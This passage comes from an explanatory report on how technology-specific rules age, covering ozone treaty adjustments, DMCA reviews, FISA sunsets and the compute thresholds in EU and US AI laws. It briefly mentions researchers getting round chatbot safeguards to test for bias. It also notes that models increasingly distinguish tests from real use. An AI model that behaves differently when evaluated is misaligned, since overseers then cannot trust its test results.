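Agencies can also skip the public comment stage when they find "good cause", for example in an emergency. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that agencies cited good cause for about 71 percent of major interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. A slow procedure can explain a delay of two to four years for an ordinary rule, but not the delays over the 40-bit limit and MTOPS, because export controls are exempt from the comment stage.

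### What a fair sample would need

This report includes these ten rules because something went wrong with them, so they can't show how often rules fail. To estimate a failure rate, a researcher would have to follow every technical rule from one year to the same end date and decide in advance what counts as failure. Two people should then date each failure separately to show how much the dates depend on judgement.

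The seven finished repairs in the table took just under seven years on average, but that average leaves out the e-mail rule and the recorder law, which have gone unrepaired for far longer. An estimate of repair time has to include such rules, and statisticians do this with the methods they use for patients who are still alive when a medical trial ends.

The sample would also need technology-neutral rules on the same subjects, made at about the same time, to show whether technology-specific rules do worse. Even then, a long repair time would not always be a fault. Salvador points out that a rule can drift from its purpose and still not be worth revising, particularly when nobody has a better rule ready.

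### Tightening by vote

Officials can update a technical rule by changing its numerical threshold, as they did with MTOPS, or by granting waivers, as the FAA does for drones. Lawmakers have also written other ways of updating rules into the original laws and treaties.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The treaty is very technology-specific because it lists chemicals by name and sets a schedule of cuts for each group. The first schedule gave industrial countries until 1999 to halve their production and use of the main CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Within a year of the treaty's signing, scientists had strong evidence that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole and that the planned cuts were too small.

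Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets member countries tighten the cuts for any chemical already on the list. A country proposes an adjustment, and the treaty's secretariat circulates it at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the countries can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Expert panels must assess the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years, which gives the countries a regular reason to review the cuts.

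An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every member, including any that voted against it, and no national parliament has to ratify it. It takes effect six months after members receive formal notice, unless they choose another date, according to the treaty text quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. Adjustments adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995 took effect for all members on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996).

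Adding a new chemical is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At their Copenhagen meeting in November 1992, the members used an adjustment to move the end of CFC production in industrial countries from 2000 to 1996, and the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* shows that this bound every member from September 1993. They also used an amendment to add HCFCs, a group of weaker ozone-destroying chemicals that industry was using in place of CFCs. The amendment took effect in June 1994, but the last countries did not ratify it until about twenty years later.

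The results are unusually good for an environmental treaty. Countries have phased out almost 99 percent of the listed ozone-destroying chemicals. In 2023 the treaty's scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica and by about 2040 over most of the world. The updates were essential, because the panel projected that ozone-destroying chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising well into this century under the 1987 schedule.

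The voting rule deserves only part of the credit, because chemical companies had developed substitutes they wanted to sell and a fund paid for developing countries to switch. In practice, members have adopted adjustments by consensus, so the vote has mattered mainly as a threat to any country thinking of holding out. Nobody can measure how much that threat achieved.

But the power covers only listed chemicals, so members could not use it to restrict HFCs, which replaced the earlier chemicals and do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Members added HFCs through a 2016 amendment, which the United States took six years to ratify. Industries can also weaken a schedule through its exceptions. Industrial countries were due to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, but American strawberry growers and others kept using it for about another decade under "critical use" exemptions,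 which governments requested each year on their behalf.

One body with the power to adjust a rule can update it faster, as the European Commission can with the computing-power threshold in the EU's AI law, but objectors have less say.

### A review every three years

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal to bypass a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress worried that locks would also stop people from doing lawful things, such as quoting a film in a documentary, so it ordered a review every three years. In each review, the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, grants exemptions for particular uses that expire after three years.

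The review happens on a fixed schedule, but people who need an exemption must petition for it and supply evidence that the ban is harming lawful uses or is likely to. In the first six reviews, they had to prove their case again each time, even if nothing had changed.

A fixed review timetable can delay the correction of an obvious error as well as prompt it. Phone companies locked handsets to their own networks, and a DMCA exemption let owners unlock them. In 2012 the Librarian of Congress refused to continue it for newly bought phones. Techdirt's *Copyright Office Will Renew Previous DMCA Exemptions Without Much Fuss* (2017) recounts the public anger that followed, and the White House called the decision a mistake. Congress restored the exemption with a separate law in 2014. The next scheduled review would not have finished until 2015.

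In 2016 the Association of American Universities and other education groups asked the U.S. Copyright Office to presume that existing exemptions should continue, so that opponents would have to show why one should end (AAU 2016). The Office replied that the statute does not allow automatic or presumptive renewal. But since the seventh review, which ended in 2018, supporters have been able to file a short petition for renewal, and the Office relies on the earlier evidence unless someone objects with good reason. Supporters cannot use this route to widen an exemption, so a use that has changed with technology still needs a full case.

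In the tenth review, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office received 43 renewal petitions and plans to recommend continuing every existing exemption except one, which lets people bypass locks to repair medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The Office found the opposition to that exemption meaningful, so supporters must argue for it as if it were new. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' evidence in February 2027 and replies in March. The decision will apply from October 2027 to October 2030.

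The short route has made unopposed exemptions much easier to renew. But a company that dislikes an exemption can force the people who rely on it to fight for it again every three years, and a company with in-house lawyers can do this more cheaply than a hospital or repair shop can respond. The three-year limit also makes it risky to build a business on an exemption. Universities complained that an exemption lets someone bypass a lock but does not allow anyone else to supply the tools for it.

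A review can consider only the question the law assigns to it. In 2024 researchers asked the Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on bypassing digital locks so that they could test whether AI systems are trustworthy, for example by getting round a chatbot's safeguards to look for bias. The Office refused, as *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* reports. It concluded that the researchers' main difficulties, such as companies closing their accounts, did not come from the ban, so an exemption would not have solved them. The Office had no power over those difficulties.

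### Powers that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. American surveillance law has the longest series of examples, because Congress has put end dates on several powers it was nervous about granting.

The best-documented example is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The act normally requires the government to show a special court that each target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Congress added Section 702 in 2008 to let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate order for each person. The court instead approves general procedures for up to a year at a time. Agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect the messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the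 Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search those messages without a warrant. Critics in both parties want to require a warrant for these searches.

Each end date has forced Congress to return to this argument. Earlier renewal cycles exceeded five years (Marquis, 2025, *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*), but in 2024 Congress renewed the power for only two. It also made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026). One put the FBI's internal approval procedures for searches into law. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had begun tightening its procedures before the 2024 act, so the act cannot explain the whole fall, and supporters and critics still disagree about how to interpret the numbers.

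The system broke down in 2026, when the power lapsed on 12 June. Proposals for a five-year and an 18-month extension had failed in April, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that the House then passed a second stopgap, of 45 days, by 261 votes to 111. By early June a three-year extension with moderate reforms looked possible. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) describes how Democrats who had supported the power refused to renew it while Pulte was the president's choice.

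Collection continued anyway because Congress had provided that existing court orders would run until they expired, and the court had approved a year of surveillance in March. Those orders will expire on 17 March 2027. Unless Congress acts, the government will then generally need an individual order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that some Democratic leaders on the intelligence committees want to renew the power before the new Congress arrives, while reformers such as Senator Ron Wyden want a warrant requirement first. As of mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill.

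A sunset clause therefore guarantees a debate, but not necessarily about whether the rule still fits the technology. An appointment, rather than any change in surveillance technology, decided the June vote. Repeated short extensions also left agencies and companies unsure what the law would be a month later.

Yet the clause put pressure on Congress to act, which the e-mail rules never did. The 180-day rule has no end date, so Congress could let even a popular reform die without consequence. If Congress ignored Section 702, the government would lose a power it valued. An end date had the same effect on an earlier surveillance power, Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which the National Security Agency had used to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The power lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress restored it the next day with a ban on bulk collection. It lapsed again in March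 2020, and Congress has never renewed it.

This leverage works against whoever wants the rule to continue. The government wants to keep its surveillance powers, so reformers gain when those are due to expire. When a rule restricts companies or individuals, its opponents only have to wait for it to expire. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many new semi-automatic weapons for ten years, defining some of them by features such as bayonet mounts. The ban expired in 2004, and its supporters have never had the votes to bring it back.

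### Standards and "best available techniques"

A law can also leave the technical details to engineers. It can cite a professional body's standard, or it can require companies to use the best methods available at the time, which lawyers often call a "state of the art" duty.

American nuclear rules cite IEEE Standard 603, which sets criteria for the safety systems of power plants, including the electronics that shut down a reactor. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers revises the standard every so often, but the rule cites the 1991 edition. Federal publishing rules allow an agency to adopt only a particular edition, since otherwise a private body could change the law without any public process. To move to the 2018 edition, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started a new rulemaking in April 2024. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final rule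 for October 2026, two and a half years after the rulemaking began and eight years after the new edition came out.

The law falls behind the standard because the agency has to act to update the law, nothing forces it to, and a small update competes with other work for staff time. In the meantime, a company that wants to follow the newer edition has to ask the regulator to accept it as an alternative.

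A duty to use the best available methods avoids this because the text never needs changing. Under a 2010 EU directive on industrial pollution, large factories and power stations need a permit based on "best available techniques". Government experts, companies and environmental groups exchange data on what the cleanest plants achieve, and the European Commission turns the results into ranges of permitted emissions. National authorities then have four years to bring existing permits into line. The Commission aims to update each set of techniques within eight years.

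For large power stations, the update took eleven years. The Commission published one reference document in 2006 and the next in 2017, and plants had until August 2021 to comply. The companies affected could also influence the update. In 2015 Greenpeace found that about half the members of the working group for power stations worked for companies subject to the limits or for their lobby groups. The group could hardly have done without those companies, which know most about how the equipment performs, but they also had an interest in what the group judged achievable.

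Poland, which burned a lot of coal, challenged the 2017 limits. In January 2021 an EU court annulled them because the Commission had used the wrong voting procedure. The court kept the limits in force for up to a year so that the Commission could readopt them, which it did that November. For ten months, operators were spending money to meet limits that a court had already annulled. They could also ask national authorities for looser limits where the cost of compliance would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit, so the limits for a particular plant still depended on a local decision.

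## Are the computing-power thresholds in AI law already out of date?

Most of the first laws on advanced AI use a threshold for training compute to decide which models they cover. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers take on extra duties once a model passes 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union, or 10^26 in California. The old MTOPS limit on computer exports measured a machine's speed instead, but these thresholds have a similar weakness because developers use far more computing every year. France and Germany were asking for a higher EU threshold a year before regulators could enforce the existing one.

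### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lawmakers wanted a test that developers could apply to themselves in advance and that regulators could check. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* why computing power suits this better than data or algorithms. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings full of chips that use a lot of electricity. Governments can restrict who buys the chips, and the calculations used in training are easy to count. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them in secret.

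Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware, and multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the time they run. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, which can each do about 10^15 operations a second, reach 10^25 in 29 days if they average 40 percent of full speed. The other starts from the design of the model. For a typical language model,

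training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token, where parameters are the numbers the model learns and tokens are the words and pieces of words it trains on. About two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, are used to process the token, and about four to work out how to correct the parameter. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold.

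Developers also know how much computing power a training run will use before they start it. According to the AI Act's preamble, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". A developer therefore has to notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

The link between training compute and ability is looser. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that tracks AI development, tested it by estimating models' training compute from their scores on standard tests. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Epoch AI also had to leave out less efficient models, because the same amount of computing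 produces more ability as methods improve.

### The thresholds so far

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
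| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 operations, with the main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | A similar test for "large frontier developers" | Takes effect in January 2027 |

President Biden's order made companies tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it when he returned to office. The order also set a lower threshold for biology models, and the later laws do not. Epoch AI looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none, so a model that works only with proteins or DNA can fall well below every threshold now in use, even if it could help someone design a pathogen.

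Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk", but its developer can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same class if it is as capable or has as much impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

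The American state laws add a revenue test. According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, but its most demanding duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

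The revenue test protects small companies as training gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, so the hardware for a given training run costs about a third less each year. Start-ups and universities will eventually be able to afford 10^26 operations. But California would also give only the lighter duties to a company that spends billions of investors' dollars on training before it earns much revenue.

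### More models above the line

The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, Epoch AI reported in November 2026. At that rate, the largest training run grows tenfold in about 17 months. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Grok-3, which xAI released 23 months later, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 22 times as much, almost exactly what fivefold yearly growth would give.

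EU negotiators agreed on a training threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, when only GPT-4 and a few other models had passed it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably had, and another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. That is the group's latest full list, and it is now far too short. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced roughly two such models a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would now be close to 70. The list also counts each training run once, however many versions of a model the developer later releases.

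The number of models above the threshold is uncertain because few developers publish their training compute. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it gives no number for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It infers that these eight passed the threshold, based on their performance and how much hardware their developers own.

The American threshold has lasted better so far. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26. But Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its projections for 2027 ranged from 10 if investment stalled to 80 if it boomed. It concluded that regulators would have to either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

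Hardware already in use has made both thresholds much easier to reach. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. If all of it trained one model at 40 percent of full speed, that model would pass the EU threshold in less than five hours and the Californian one in about two days.

A longer list of models means more work for regulators. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August. A threshold that covered a handful of companies in 2023 could leave those staff spread thinly over models that are no longer remarkable.

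### Capable models below the line

Meanwhile, developers are learning to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP would take between about 1.7 × 10^23 and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP a year later.

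| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The range is so wide partly because researchers measure different things. A threefold yearly fall matches a 2024 study that measured how well models predict text, leaving out gains from later stages of training. The highest estimate is hard to believe as a long-run rate, because after three years a single H100 could train a model as good as GPT-4 in just under three days. That estimate more likely describes a burst of progress on particular tasks.

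Even the slow rate is enough to undermine a fixed threshold, as DeepSeek's V3 model shows. V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and did better on standard tests. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula above gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's total and a third of the EU threshold. The presumption of systemic risk therefore covers GPT-4 but not the better-performing V3.

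### Thinking longer and copying a stronger model

Both laws count the computing used to make a model, but developers increasingly improve results by using more computing when the model runs. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and may try a problem several times. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including this extra computing at run time, but that larger training runs still help.

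None of the threshold rules surveyed in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) covers computing at inference. Ansari suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, but the effect is real enough that Epoch AI stopped using test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models.

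The laws do cover part of this shift. Developers teach models to reason by training them further, and California's definition includes the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. The AI Act's preamble has similar wording. But the laws do not count the computing that customers pay for each time a model reasons through an answer. Barnett points out that a dangerous amount of it might still need large data centres, which governments could monitor, but a training threshold would not help them do so.

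Developers can also use distillation, in which they put many questions to a stronger model, record its answers and reasoning, and train a smaller model to produce similar text. The smaller model gains some of the stronger one's ability with very little computing, because generating the answers takes a tiny fraction of the computing that went into the stronger model.

In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere showed how little computing power it can take to improve a model's reasoning. They further trained Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning that a Google model had written. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. When made to reason for longer, the resulting model, s1, beat OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, on competition mathematics. Mathematics is a narrow test, and s1 owed most of its ability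 to the original Qwen model, but by the formula above, training even that model took only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The EU's rule for companies that modify other people's models would not cover the Stanford team's work either, because the team used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into the original model. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a company that modifies a model takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing.

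Ansari also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list reusing parts of existing models and enlarging a smaller model among the ways to stay below a threshold. All of these methods save money, so a developer may use them without trying to avoid the law. By contrast, Nvidia had to redesign a product to get under the AI-chip limits.

### Should the number go up or down?

The right change to a threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise as the computing power used to train them grows. At fivefold growth a year, the EU's December 2023 threshold of 10^25 operations would have reached about 1.25 × 10^27 by now. A threshold meant to cover every model that can do what GPT-4 could do has to fall, because efficiency gains let developers match GPT-4 with less computing power. At the slowest estimate of those gains, it would now be about 4 × 10^23,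 more than 3,000 times lower than the first figure.

The lower number would cover many models. The Commission already uses 10^23 FLOP as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose AI, which carries lighter duties. The Stack reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level, and possibly another 126.

GAO and the Defense Department disagreed in much the same way over whether the limit on computer exports should follow the market or depend on what a buyer could do with the machine.

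The AI Act's definitions mostly support raising the threshold over time. They define high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. By that standard, the threshold of 10^25 operations is plainly out of date. It covers models trained with about a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known training run at around 5 × 10^26 operations. But the Act regulates these models partly because of possible harm to public health and safety. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after better models appear, although people may have built better defences by then.

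One American rule had a threshold that would have risen automatically. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted any model less powerful than the best one whose weights were public. Each time someone published the weights of a more powerful model, fewer closed models would have needed a licence. This suits export control, because there is little point in restricting what anyone can download. It would work badly in a safety law, because publishing a dangerous model would exempt less powerful closed models from regulation.

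### Europe's unused power

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU's threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep it in line with the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July that the Commission would brief national governments on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer known for warning about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the classification. Erben and colleagues, in a study that Ansari cites, recommended a threshold of 10^26 and periodic reviews.

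According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its internal priorities for 2026 but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Yet clear criteria matter most for capable models below the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

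The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, when Ansari listed it as in force. The European Parliament and national governments normally have three months to object to a delegated act, so any change the Commission adopted since then could hardly have taken effect by early December.

On Epoch AI's estimates, raising the threshold to 10^26 would have removed at least 23 of the 33 models on its 2025 list from the presumption, including both models from Mistral, the leading French developer. That probably explains some of France's enthusiasm for the change. The Commission has a reason to hesitate, because it would be releasing most of the models it had just begun to supervise. Companies that have already prepared to comply may also prefer stable rules, and Bertuzzi describes the issue as a test of how well the law can combine adaptability with predictability.

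Repairing the threshold has taken about 17 months so far, counting from July 2025. Most of the older rules in this history took four years or more to repair, but frontier training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 now, as Erben and colleagues recommended, it would be about as far behind the largest models as 10^25 was when governments began to complain.

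The delay resembles what happened with the encryption limits, when officials had the power to act but disagreed about what they wanted. Someone still has to decide whether the threshold is meant to keep up with the most advanced models or to identify models with dangerous abilities.

### California's yearly review

California's SB 53 requires a yearly review but leaves any changes to legislators. An earlier version would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced this power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology recommending changes, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The first report is due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

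The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains that the rules should apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". California has therefore chosen a threshold that rises with the frontier. The California Legislature also asked the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because Epoch AI has to guess most of its figures and, as Ansari notes, no government has an independent way to check what developers report.

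Even if the department proposes a change next month, it would probably not apply before January 2028, because California statutes normally take effect the January after they pass. By then the largest training runs could be five times bigger than today's. Who the law covers may also matter more, because in November 2026 the state announced plans for mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

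### Thresholds as a first filter

Most defenders of thresholds want training compute used as a first filter, not as a measure of danger. It would tell regulators which few developers to examine, and tests of the model itself would then determine what its developer must do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises lawmakers to make sure they can replace the measure itself, and not only change the number. American officials took more than ten years to replace MTOPS.

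The main argument for using computing power as a filter is that the alternatives are worse. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, and testing thousands of models would cost far more than counting operations. Bengio and colleagues add that tests have become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A rule based only on test results would also give developers a reason to train models that score badly.

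Sara Hooker, an AI researcher whose work Ansari summarises, thinks compute thresholds are shortsighted. She argues that more training compute does not reliably mean more risk, and that the relationship keeps changing as developers find other ways to improve models. Other critics would replace the single number with a weighted set of measures. Ansari thinks thresholds are useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but are not enough on their own.

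How much the criticism matters depends on which mistake the threshold makes. If it covers too many models, companies do some unnecessary paperwork and regulators waste time, but if it misses a dangerous model, nobody examines that model at all. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem, which comes from growth in training compute, but worsens the second and more serious one, which comes from efficiency gains, distillation and longer reasoning.

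The EU's 10^25 threshold is outdated but still usable, because the EU can correct the threshold's errors one model at a time. Developers can contest the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a capable model below it. The second power is the important one for a model such as DeepSeek's, but it depends on a small staff noticing which of several hundred smaller models deserve attention.

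The American states rely much more heavily on their thresholds. California's SB 53 does not cover a model below 10^26 operations, whatever it can do, and no official can add it. That threshold is newer and higher than the EU's, so it still picks out models close to the frontier, but it misses capable models that take less computing. New York's legislature addressed part of this problem in the bill it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, which has no such clause. Even the original clause would not have covered s1, which the Stanford team trained in 26 minutes for well under $100.

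## How have other AI rules aged?

Computing thresholds are only a small part of the first AI laws. EU legislators rewrote two basic parts of the AI Act while it was still a draft, and amended it in 2026, days before most of its rules were due to apply. Only some of these changes had much to do with new technology.

### The list of techniques

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal defined an AI system as software that is built with one or more listed techniques and can produce "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions", according to Stanford HAI's briefing *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). An annex listed the techniques in three groups: machine learning, including deep learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules written by people; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation,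 and search and optimisation methods.

A European Parliament summary presented this definition as "future-proof", and the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *Artificial intelligence act* described it as technology-neutral. That description had some basis, because the Commission would have been able to update the annex by delegated act. But a scope that names techniques is technology-specific, however easy the list is to change. Denmark asked for a technology-neutral approach in November 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *DK comments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

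The list's main fault was that it covered too much. Ordinary software often uses statistics and optimisation, for example to plan delivery routes. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the national governments, dropped the third entry to separate AI from simpler software (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Commission would have had the power to specify the other two in more detail.

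The final Act has no list and instead defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Parliament had wanted wording close to the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so that laws in different places would match. The preamble still gives machine learning and logic-based approaches as examples.

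The Commission's technical list of April 2021 covered ChatGPT, which is a deep learning system, so the list isn't an example of one that aged badly. Its statistics entry was a drafting defect, because it was too broad from the start.

### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 months after the proposal, exposed a weakness in a part of the draft that named no technique. The proposal based its main duties on how a system would be used, and another annex listed the "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, marking students' tests and scoring people's creditworthiness. Whether a system was high-risk depended on what its provider intended it for. A company that trains a general-purpose model might intend it for none of these uses, although its customers can use it for all of them. The proposal would have required little more of such a company than making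 sure that people knew they were talking to a machine.

Governments had noticed the gap before ChatGPT. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, suggested that offering a general-purpose system should not by itself bring a company under the Act. The Council had moved the other way by the time it adopted its position on 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had been released only six days before, so officials had written the text earlier. According to *The EU agrees that artificial intelligence should be closely regulated*, a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the text recognised general-purpose AI as a system that someone later builds into a high-risk one. Some high-risk duties would have applied to it once the Commission had worked out how.

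After ChatGPT, legislators began to regulate the model itself, regardless of its use. In June 2023 Parliament voted to require developers of "foundation models" to assess risks, and developers of generative models to summarise the copyrighted material they had trained on. That November France, Germany and Italy objected to binding duties and proposed codes of conduct instead. The December 2023 agreement kept binding duties, put them in a separate chapter, and set heavier ones for models that pose systemic risk. The computing threshold helps to identify those models.

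The repair took about a year from ChatGPT's release, much less time than repairs to most of the older rules. It was quick partly because the Act was still a draft and legislators were already negotiating over every article. If they had passed it before the end of 2022, they would have had to reopen it. Slow lawmaking helped here only because the important change in technology happened to come before the vote.

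### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays the duties for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delays the duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

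The regulation's preamble gives late standards and late national authorities as the reasons. The Act sets broad requirements, for example on accuracy and human oversight, and leaves technical detail to European standards bodies. Regulators presume that a company following an official standard complies with the law. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards by April 2025 and later extended the deadline to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both dates. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. Several governments were also late in setting up enforcement authorities.

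The postponement was a failure of preparation and is weak evidence about whether the rules fit the technology. Companies would have had no standards to follow in August 2026 even if AI had stopped improving in 2024. Fast-changing methods may have made the standards harder to write, but the legislators did not give that as a reason for the postponement.

The delay gives the rules more time to become outdated. The Commission drew up the original list of high-risk uses in April 2021, and the revised list will first bind companies more than six and a half years later. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers significantly change the design. A company can therefore start selling a hiring tool before December 2027 and keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities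 must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### New bans and a new list of techniques

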